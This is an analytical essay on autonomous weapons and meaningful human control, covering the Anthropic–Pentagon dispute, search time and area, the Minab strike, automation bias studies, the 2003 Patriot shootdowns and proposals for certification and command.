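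Michael thinks the military should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should not impose its own judgement because it believes Congress has not kept up. He says companies that don't want the armed forces to use their products for war shouldn't sell to them. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. But he thinks a company may refuse to supply a product for a job the product cannot do safely. Both accept that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the change.

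Anthropic knows best what it has trained and tested Claude to do, while the Pentagon knows more about what threatens a base and what else could protect it. Neither is a neutral judge, because Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect and the Pentagon wants the weapons. Under the 2023 directive, Michael is also one of the officials who review them.

A single supplier's refusal also achieves little if others agree, and Michael says that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the company that refuses has the most reliable model, the military could even end up with a worse weapon. Commanders and the public do at least learn from a refusal that the people who built a system doubt it is ready.

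Others would leave the decision to neither side. Albergotti noted that writers at Lawfare argued that Congress should set the terms, not a defense secretary and a chief executive bargaining with each other. Michael De Dora of the campaign group Access Now said that neither a company nor the Pentagon should be allowed to define safe or lawful AI targeting for itself (Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026)). Congress could require tests by people who neither build the weapon nor want to buy it, but it would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

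Access Now's allies also think Anthropic drew its line in the wrong place. Four organisations told the California court that a ban on full autonomy overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous uses of AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). This is a serious objection to an argument based on reliability, because a model too error-prone to choose a target alone may also suggest the wrong one to a person. Amodei's exclusion allows that as long as the person can be relied on to notice the mistake.

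## How time and area affect what a commander can foresee

More reliable software would reduce a weapon's mistakes about what its sensors detect, but its commander still couldn't know on Monday who will be in a village on Thursday. People who want limits on time and area see this as the main problem with long, wide searches, because the commander's reasons for sending the weapon may no longer hold by the time it strikes. Defenders of existing law answer that every weapon involves some delay between decision and effect, and that commanders already have to allow for it. The disagreement is largely about whether a day's search over a district differs in kind from six minutes over a field, or only in degree.

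Search times and areas are growing in small steps. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, written for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) looked at ten weapons and found that lighter parts and longer battery life were letting such machines operate for longer and travel farther. The Mini Harpy, a small Israeli munition that homes in on radars, can fly for two hours and has a range of 100 kilometres. The Seagull, an uncrewed Israeli boat, can stay out for more than four days, although people fire its gun by remote control. Kayser expected more small steps rather than a single turning point, so governments may never face an obvious moment to object.

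### How knowledge goes out of date

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the human decision and its consequences, and on what could change in between. Devitt gives the example of an expert archer, who controls an arrow by reading the wind and releasing during a lull. The wind can still push the arrow off course once it is in the air.

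An arrow flies for a few seconds, so little can change before it lands, but during a search that lasts a day, families may return to a road that was empty at launch, or a tank company may drive off in the night and leave only tractors behind. The enemy may work out what the weapon is looking for and put out decoys. The ICRC also cites hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. It expects such changes to become more likely, and larger, as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid.

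Guns like Phalanx largely avoid this problem because, as Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out in *Increasing complexity*, they stay in one place and have their users beside them. (A gun on a warship moves with the ship, but so does its crew.) A weapon that flies off to search for targets leaves its users behind, and they find it harder to predict where and when it will attack.

A commander can also be right about a distant district without knowing what is in it. Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. In Devitt's example, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building. Civilians happen to be there, so the crew's belief is true, but only by luck. A commander who launched a weapon on Monday and has heard nothing since is in much the same position on Thursday. They may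 correctly believe that the district is still empty, but they would believe the same if it had filled with people.

Information can also be years out of date before an attack begins. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Targeting officials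 relied on imagery about seven years old.

The pace of the campaign made it less likely that anyone would recheck targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, though he regards the first data on a target as only a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

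The missiles at Minab hit the building that people had chosen. Even a missile that arrived within seconds would have hit the school. The age of a commander's information when a weapon strikes is its age at launch plus the time the weapon has spent flying and searching. A time limit on the search therefore cannot correct a database that is already seven years out of date. Supporters of time limits also need a rule that someone must have looked at the area recently, which is harder to satisfy for a roaming weapon because there is much more area to look at.

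### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much time and area can matter. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real weapon.

Suppose that civilian objects that could pass for a target, such as trucks, appear at a rate of c per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon mistakes each one for a target with probability p. If the weapon can strike repeatedly, then:

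expected wrongful strikes = c × p × area × time

Let c be 0.5, so that one such truck appears in each square kilometre every two hours, and let p be 0.01. A weapon that searches a field of 0.25 km² for six minutes will make 0.000125 wrongful strikes on average, or one in every 8,000 missions. If the same weapon searches an area 400 times larger (100 km²) for 240 times as long (24 hours), 1,200 civilian trucks will appear on average, and it will strike 12 of them.

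In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002), Jacques, an engineer at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a similar method for munitions that search a wide area. Jacques multiplies the density of objects that could fool the software by the probability that it mistakes one of them for a target. The result is the false target attack rate, which earlier analyses had found to be the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed. The rate depends on the surroundings as well as the software, and would be much lower for a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert than for one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Jacques counts objects per square kilometre searched. The calculation here also includes a rate per hour, because people and vehicles keep arriving.

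In the formula, doubling either the search time or the area doubles the expected harm, with no threshold at any particular duration or size. If the formula captured everything relevant, a long search would differ from a short one only in degree.

But the commander also has to know c. For the short search, they can look at the field shortly before launch, and even if their estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the risk is still only one wrongful strike in 800 missions. For the 100 km² search, c is an average over motorways and empty hillsides, and over the middle of the night and market day. The same tenfold error there means 120 wrongful strikes instead of 12. A large error is therefore tolerable in the short search but not in the long one, where even a careful commander is much more likely to make it. This is a good reason to treat the two searches differently, though whether it counts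 as a difference in kind is partly a matter of definition.

Time and area also affect foresight in somewhat different ways, although the formula treats them alike. It gives the same expected number of wrongful strikes for watching 1 km² for 24 hours as for searching 24 km² for one hour. The commander can find out what is in the small area at launch but has to guess how it will change. The one-hour search leaves less time for change, but the larger area contains more that the commander never knew about.

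### Weapons that strike only once

Twelve wrongful strikes would require a weapon or swarm with many munitions. Many loitering munitions can strike only once, and for these a more useful measure is the probability that a strike, if it happens, is wrongful.

Let real targets appear at a rate of t per square kilometre per hour, and let the weapon recognise each with probability d. It attacks the first thing it takes for a target, so the chance that its strike is wrong is:

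cp / (cp + td)

With t = 0.05 and d = 0.8, the weapon correctly recognises 0.04 targets and mistakes 0.005 other objects for targets per square kilometre per hour. About 11% of its strikes are therefore against objects that aren't targets.

Area alone does not change this share, because a larger area adds real targets and civilian trucks in the same proportion. Jacques's equations imply the same result for a single munition among many targets. A longer search does not change the share either, as long as the rates stay the same.

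Stale information does change it. If nine-tenths of the real targets leave after launch, 56% of strikes are wrong. As in the earlier comparison between a test range and a region full of civilian vehicles, the mix of objects has changed and the software has not. Other changes can do just as much damage:

| Change after launch | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Nine-tenths of the real targets leave | 56% |
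| Ten times as many civilian trucks appear | 56% |
| Enemy disguises cut recognition of real targets from 80% to 8% | 56% |
| Nine-tenths of the targets leave and ten times as many trucks appear | 93% |

A commander who calculated the risk at launch would have accepted 11% without knowing that it had become five or eight times as high.

The size of the search still affects whether the weapon strikes at all. In six minutes over the small field, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding anything to attack, so the chance of a wrongful strike is tiny. Over 100 km² and 24 hours, it is practically certain to attack something, and the chance of a wrongful strike rises to the full 11%, or to 56% if the targets have gone.

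A limit on time and area therefore also protects against outdated information. Suppose the commander restricts the weapon to 10 km² for one hour. If the information is correct, the weapon has about a 32% chance of hitting a real target and a 4% chance of a wrongful strike. If nine-tenths of the targets have left, the chance of hitting a real one drops to about 4%, but the chance of a wrongful strike rises only to about 5%, and the mission nearly always ends without a strike. Without the limit, the weapon would keep searching until it found something that looked like a target.

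These figures assume that the rates are steady averages and that the weapon sees every object that appears in its area and examines it once. One drone could not watch 100 km² continuously. If it saw only a tenth of the objects, it would make 1.2 wrongful strikes instead of 12, though the share of strikes that are wrong would stay the same. The calculation leaves out objects that were already there at launch, as if the commander had checked them all. It also leaves out civilians standing next to a real target, so it understates the harm. The figures also assume that errors are independent of each other, which is often untrue of real software.

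### Shared software faults

If errors are independent, the weapon that strikes repeatedly will nearly always make between 5 and 20 wrongful strikes in its 24 hours over 100 km², which is terrible but predictable.

Now suppose that the software makes no mistakes in nine districts out of ten. In the tenth, people drive a type of truck that the software was not trained on, and it misidentifies one in ten of those trucks as a target. The average over all ten districts is still 12 wrongful strikes, but nine commanders have none and the tenth has about 120. The nine missions without mistakes would therefore be poor evidence of how the software would perform in the tenth district.

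Weapons that carry the same software share its faults, which makes it less useful to have one check another. Jacques gives an example with three types of object that are not targets. The software mistakes the first type for a target 5% of the time, the second 10% and the third 20%. The types make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the objects in the area, so the average error rate is 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that another will mistake the same object rises to 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to one of the more confusing types.

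Suppose two munitions must agree before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would misidentify the same object once in 100 encounters. With Jacques's mix of objects, this happens about 1.45 times in 100. If the munitions always failed on the same objects, it would happen ten times in 100, as often as with a single munition.

Armed forces also have a military reason to avoid false attacks, since a munition that hits a civilian truck can't then be used against a tank. In Jacques's comparison, which treated errors as independent, requiring two munitions to agree raised the chance of destroying the target from about 20% to 49% when false attacks were common. When false attacks were rare, the requirement lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the munitions sometimes failed to agree about the real target. Jacques suggests making errors less alike by sending munitions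 past an object on different paths or from different directions. A different kind of sensor might help more, as might a person who doesn't rely on the same software.

### Landmines and recognition software

Landmines provide the best real evidence of how time changes the effects of a weapon that nobody deactivates. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which summarises the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50%, to 1,602, as large numbers of civilians returned home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024.

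Most of the soldiers whom the explosives in Syria might once have hit had presumably gone, and families had come back, so in the formula t had fallen almost to zero while c had risen. The explosives had not become more sensitive, but when no real targets are left, every strike is wrong, however small p is.

The worldwide total does not measure the effect of time alone, because it mixes several causes. It includes unexploded shells and bombs, which explode late because they failed to explode when used. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the total to new use of mines, and Myanmar, which had the most casualties of any country, is still at war. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) puts the number of people killed or injured by improvised mines that victims set off, by stepping on them or catching a tripwire, at 1,530.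 Syria is the clearest case of the effect of time, because the increase came after the fighting and the campaign's researchers attribute it to people returning.

Mines also differ from the weapons in dispute because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, and some stay armed for decades. States have limited how long some mines may stay active, and a drone that runs out of fuel after two hours already has such a limit. Mines are therefore strong evidence that a weapon can outlast the situation its user had in mind, but weak evidence about how much goes wrong within a few hours.

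Recognition software tends to do worse on images that look different from those it learned from, so the usual concern is a change of surroundings. The ICRC warns about what could happen in darkness and bad weather but does not measure how often it happens. Jacques suggests testing the sensor and software on flights without attacking anything, to find out how often they mistake one type of object for another and whether the angle of view matters. Such tests can give a good estimate of p for the objects on the test range, but testers would still have to estimate the density of those objects separately for each place.

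The history of these weapons fits this concern. Kayser notes that, apart from landmines, weapons that detect their own targets mostly began at sea and in the air, where there are fewer objects and a plainer background. On land there are many more civilians and kinds of object. Manufacturers often say that an operator must approve each strike by a loitering munition. They may say this partly to protect their reputations, so it doesn't prove that the software would fail without an operator. But a wider search on land will usually cover more kinds of ground, each of which is partly a new test for the software.

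The evidence on mines covers real casualties, but from very crude weapons. The evidence on software is closer to the weapons under debate but contains much less about actual harm. Someone who trusts modern sensors can reasonably discount the mine evidence to some extent, but they still have to account for targets leaving, because the formula gives the same result for good sensors once no targets are left to find.

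### Waiting for a safer moment

More time can also improve control, because a weapon does not have to attack the first thing it sees. Devitt's archer controls the arrow better by waiting for a lull, and a loitering munition, unlike an artillery shell, can also wait. Devitt also imagines a child walking into a building after someone has fired at it. For most of history, the projectile would have landed anyway. A weapon that noticed the child and turned away would be better, and one that could recognise a playground might have spared the school at Minab.

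The illustrative figures support this reply. Suppose engineers set the single-use weapon to attack only when the match is very close. It then recognises 40% of real targets instead of 80%, but mistakes only one civilian truck in 1,000 for a target. The share of its strikes that are wrong falls from 11% to about 2%. If nine-tenths of the real targets leave, the share is 20%, compared with 56% under the looser setting. A weapon that requires a closer match usually takes longer to find something to attack, so a very short time limit could push engineers towards software that accepts weaker matches.

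This works only if the weapon can detect the danger and its designers have programmed it to hold back. A camera may show a child in a doorway but not the families in a cellar. Designers also have reasons to favour speed, because the target may leave while the weapon waits. Kayser quotes the Mini Harpy's manufacturer, which recommends the munition for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time and says that it waits for one to appear, then destroys it within seconds. In this case, the long flight time is meant to help the munition catch its target rather than to give civilians time to leave.

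How the weapon uses the extra time also matters. A munition that circles over one known tank until the street is empty uses the time to collect more information about a single strike. If it spends the same hours crossing the province, it detects more objects but may collect no more information about any of them. The reply is therefore a good argument for long endurance over a small area, but a much weaker one for a wide search.

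Waiting does not require autonomy either. An operator with a video link can watch the same tank and wait for the same empty street, and can also ask a colleague whether the building next door is still a clinic. The ICRC argues that features built into a weapon do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that reduces harm to civilians by letting a person intervene, the law may require that choice. The case for letting the machine wait on its own is strongest where jamming has cut the link, but there the commander also stops receiving news of what has changed. Devitt suggests that a drone that normally relies on several sources to identify a target might have to withdraw if it loses all but its own camera.

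## When a person's choice of target counts as control

An operator watching a tank by video can notice things the weapon would miss, but this helps only if the operator really decides what to hit. People often assume the operator does so at the supervised end of the range, where a person selects each target or approves each strike. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms control advocate, questioned this assumption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asking what "selecting" a target consists of (Gubrud, 2015).

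### Four ways to select a target

A person can pick out an individual target, such as a particular ship. They can specify a type, such as any radar of a certain model, or a place, such as a field. They can also accept a target that a machine suggests. Gubrud pointed out that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 did not explain how an operator had to specify a target, and he feared that the answer would become more permissive as technology improved.

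In the manufacturer's promotional video for the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet and picks out one ship among several, without contact with any person. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Even if an officer has chosen the ship, the missile still has to identify that ship among the objects it detects. Its software scores how well each object matches a stored description, and the missile attacks when the score passes a threshold. Designers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the missile would never attack. The remaining risk of hitting the wrong ship is small when the target is alone at sea and larger when a cruise liner is nearby.

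Scharre and Horowitz told Gubrud they would rather reserve the word "decision" for what the person does. Gubrud replied that even the Terminator might then qualify as semi-autonomous, if a person gave it its orders. Heller has since argued that critics wrongly treat weapons as deciding the way people do. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that the critics' objection does not depend on that assumption, because a machine need not think like a human to take over a role that used to require human judgement.

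Gubrud would call any weapon autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human intervention. This definition is simple, but it groups the locked-on drone with Harpy, although the drone's operator has seen the target and Harpy's crew may not know their target exists. Gubrud recognises that the definition covers many ordinary missiles and would exempt or regulate some of them by name.

It seems useful to ask how many objects within the weapon's reach fit what the person specified. Only one object fits "the tank by the bridge", but six or none may fit "any tank of that model in the valley", and the commander may not know how many. Choosing an area can make everything in it a target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who said that after a launch "everything will be dead" in the selected area.

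This question does not work when a machine suggests the target. The screen may show exactly one vehicle, but the software found it and the person only checks the suggestion, so the person's control depends on how good that check is. Gubrud calls a weapon that waits only for a "Go" nearly autonomous, because an engineer could easily remove that step.

### Accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that deserves trust.

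Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with partly hidden aircraft and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

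The chance of switching answers after AI advice was about 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how much they understand. But these figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure reliance on the machine, not mistakes. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

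Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's newer study, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), is closer to the military question. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

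Both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often. But the researchers seem to have counted people whose first answer already matched the advice, and who had nothing to change. If so, the figures overstate how often people rejected good advice and understate how often bad advice misled people who had started with the right answer.

The study is some evidence that military education helps, but it can't show which part matters. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were students earning a tiny amount of course credit, and they were not under fire. The test also could not detect the second kind of automation bias, in which a person overlooks something because the machine gave no warning.

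Better software could make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system suggests the wrong target once in a thousand times, its operator may have approved hundreds of good suggestions in a row before a bad one appears, and have little reason to expect it. Armed forces therefore can't assume that a person will catch the remaining errors.

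Ignoring the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile, and therefore as a direct threat to the Patriot crew.

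The Tornado should have identified itself by radio. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary records that the battery sent an electronic query and received no reply, that the track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and that the crew launched. They had followed their rules of engagement. The British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and the wide classification criteria among the contributory factors. FlightGlobal (2004) adds the crew's training and firing doctrine. It also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". The crew still fired the missile, so the term seems to mean that the battery was working without its normal communications.

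The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria were so broad because they covered radar-homing missiles from around the world. It reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. That is longer than a Phalanx crew would have, but extra time helps little when there is nothing else to check. The classification came from the Patriot's own radar and software, and the one separate check, the radio query, had failed without the aircraft's crew knowing. According to The Register (2004), the British findings described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

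The second missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated system and was made worse by a habit of defaulting to its automated settings.

These accidents are standard examples of automation bias, but that label may be unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They believed a missile was heading for them and had almost no evidence against what the screen showed, so even more sceptical operators might have fired. Horowitz and Scharre require an informed, conscious decision, and the crew's decision was conscious but badly informed. Narrower criteria and a second source of information would have been a stronger remedy than telling crews to trust the machine less.

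The two accidents show that a weapon is not necessarily under control just because a person gives the final order. They are not enough to estimate how often supervision fails, because crews who rightly hold their fire are seldom investigated.

### Reasons and responsibility

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that apply regardless of who activates the weapon. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept that they are morally responsible for its effects.

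The Patriot battery did badly on tracking. Its commanders wanted to stop missiles and spare allied aircraft, but the presence of an allied aircraft did not change what the system reported. Tracing is harder to assess because the crew could answer for firing but may not have understood how broad the criteria were. Whoever wrote the criteria presumably did, but was not there to see what was flying over Kuwait.

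A weapon can pass this test without anyone approving each strike. Phalanx might pass on a warship far from other traffic, where its crew's main reason for using it is to stop fast objects closing on the ship. A system in which one person approves forty suggestions an hour might fail. Tracking would be especially difficult to achieve with the roaming weapon, because many more reasons not to strike could arise over several weeks. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire after launch, for example, a weapon without a radio link could not respond to it.

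The test is useful for finding what went wrong in a particular system, but it sets no threshold for how responsive a weapon has to be, and no weapon responds to every reason its commander has. People can also disagree about whose reasons count, since a commander and the family living next to the target may have quite different ones.

### Measuring the human share

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer offer a number instead. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in a system's actions comes from the person and not from the machine. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the decision to fire to an operator, their formula is:

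human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's decision to fire or not, and Y is the machine's label, "target" or "not a target". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how uncertain the operator's decision is before anyone sees the label, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. The share is zero if the label settles what the operator will do and 100% if it makes no difference to the decision.

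Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules it equally often whichever label it gives. The operator then fires at half of all objects, so H(X) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the operator overrules one label in ten:

H(X|Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

The human share is therefore about 47%. Other rates give these results:

| How often the operator overrules the machine | Human share |
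|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 1 time in 20 | 29% |
| 1 time in 10 | 47% |
| Half the time | 100% |

Douer and Meyer then model a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has some separate information about each object. The human share depends mainly on the sensitivity of the operator and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the human share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. The operator can overrule any of the machine's labels but rarely has a good reason to. The share is the same whether the operator is in or on the loop, though the model leaves out the time needed to decide.

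The share rises if the person and the machine's designers have very different priorities. An operator who thinks hitting a civilian is far worse than the designers did will overrule the machine more often, even if the machine identifies targets more accurately. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, this difference in priorities raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a promise to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and may leave someone legally liable for results they barely influenced. The Patriot crew would probably have scored even lower than the operator in the model, because they had little information of their own.

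However, a high share is not always good. The person in the last row of the table might as well be tossing a coin, yet gets the highest possible score. A careful officer who checks every label and agrees with all of them scores zero. An army could even raise its score by installing a worse machine. The formula can identify an operator who has no influence, but judging whether an operator's influence does any good requires other evidence.

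### Certification before use

If having a person involved at the moment of attack often adds little, it may be better to involve people earlier. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

Cummings starts from two disasters in which people were in control. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One controller on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots did not know this. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Planners working from faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates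 for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Unlike the pilots, who had little time and an uncertain target, the planners had a fixed target and time to check it.

Her scheme has two layers. First, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Second, tests must show that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than a person could. She thinks the Tomahawk missile already satisfies the second layer against fixed, well-mapped buildings. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever met that standard, she believes armed forces would have a duty to use it. Manufacturers would lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

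Cummings wrote in 2019 that computer vision was nowhere near good enough for moving targets. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but this does not make her argument outdated, because the argument depends on a weapon's test results. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, similarly recommended that governments focus more on reducing mistaken attacks and less on the process of human control.

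Certification still depends on the first layer. Even perfect certification of the Tomahawk would not have saved anyone in the school at Minab, because people had selected the building. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says it is clear who is accountable. With a roaming weapon, the first layer is mostly missing because there is no particular target to certify.

A certificate may also increase automation bias. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% for one described as still in testing. The researchers see this as well-placed trust, and outside a laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Soldiers who sensibly trust a system more because it has a good certificate will also trust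 it more when the certificate is unreliable or was issued for a different kind of terrain.

### Command instead of control

A US Army War College Press monograph (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole process of an attack, rather than concentrate on what an operator can do after activation. Others want to replace the word "control" with "command". Officers are responsible for subordinates whose movements they don't direct, so perhaps they could be responsible for machines in the same way.

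Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People with the authority to do so would set out what an autonomous system may do in future situations. They would prepare by working with the system in exercises and simulations. A simulation could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds enough for people to examine each decision, or speed up an undersea patrol that is uneventful for weeks. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

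Devitt's directive would improve on a hurried approval because it gives people time to think and leaves a record. But patients who sign care directives accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of strangers. Care directives also run into situations that nobody foresaw, and then a doctor or relative at the bedside has to interpret them. A weapon that has lost its radio link has nobody to do this. Devitt presents the directive as a method and does not specify the limits it should contain.

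Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, the doctrine under which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would act independently within the commander's intent. They argue that direct control sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when an enemy jams the link.

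Of the doctrine's main principles, their own survey lists only the acceptance of risk as fully applicable to machines. It marks mutual trust as not applicable, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as both yes and no. This matters because mission command relies partly on subordinates understanding what the commander leaves unsaid. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road by noon will normally stop if a column of refugees appears, and can face trial for failing to. Unless a machine can interpret a purpose as reliably, "the commander's intent" is in practice a target profile with some limits on time and area. Officers would command the weapon in name, but most of the control would come from those limits.

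### A firefight in Khowst

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, thinks that in close ground combat someone must make the decision on the spot. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he supports this with a mistake of his own. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and getting closer. His snipers, using powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

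Ramos tells this story in defence of human judgement, although he got it wrong despite having good equipment and highly trained soldiers. He accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions, but he wants it to inform the decision, not make it. He argues that a soldier can use context and behaviour to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, while software only compares patterns of pixels with what it has learned.

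He would accept autonomous weapons more readily at high altitude or over open ocean, where there are fewer objects they could misidentify. That fits the history of weapons such as Phalanx, but the errors by Patriot missile systems occurred in the sky.

This case disproves the claim that an experienced person with plenty of information will always choose the right target. It also shows what accepting responsibility looks like. It cannot show how often platoon leaders get such decisions right. It also cannot show whether a machine would have done better, because nobody knows what a machine would have concluded from the same reports. The three reports that persuaded Ramos may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an enemy are more likely to see one, and software that used the same reports might have made the same mistake.

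Other soldiers' memories are also inconclusive. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed recalls manning a machine gun in Iraq in 2009 with a house full of women and children in his sector, and never firing during a twenty-minute fight. In Ukraine, his commander refused to let him drop a grenade on a quiet Russian post, because the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. Reed doubts that a machine would have made that decision. He also describes a report that members of another unit he served with had shot bound prisoners, with no machine involved.

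## What combat use since 2020 shows

Reed's commander in Ukraine could forbid a strike because a person was flying the drone and its radio link worked. Jamming now often cuts that link, and both armies have drones that carry on without it. Anyone who proposes limits on autonomy must assume that armed forces will keep to them even when this makes fighting harder. The war in Ukraine is the best test of that assumption so far, although most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side.

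### A tank the operator had chosen

In November 2025 a Ukrainian operator picked out what was probably a Russian tank through the camera of a small attack drone. The radio link then failed, and software steered the drone the rest of the way. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes the strike in Salon.

The operator chose the vehicle, and the software decided only how to reach it. McAuliffe does not say how far the drone flew by itself. One Ukrainian guidance module takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h would cover in 18 seconds. The operator could not have called the drone off in that time, but little would have changed on the ground. If the operator had mistaken a tractor for a tank, the software would have hit the tractor.

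McAuliffe's account is brief and mentions no casualties, but similar attacks make it easy to believe. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service sent drones against bombers at four Russian air bases. According to LiFO's *Πώς η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη καθοδήγησε τα drone της Ουκρανίας*, drones that lost their signal kept to a planned route, and their warheads detonated automatically at the designated target.

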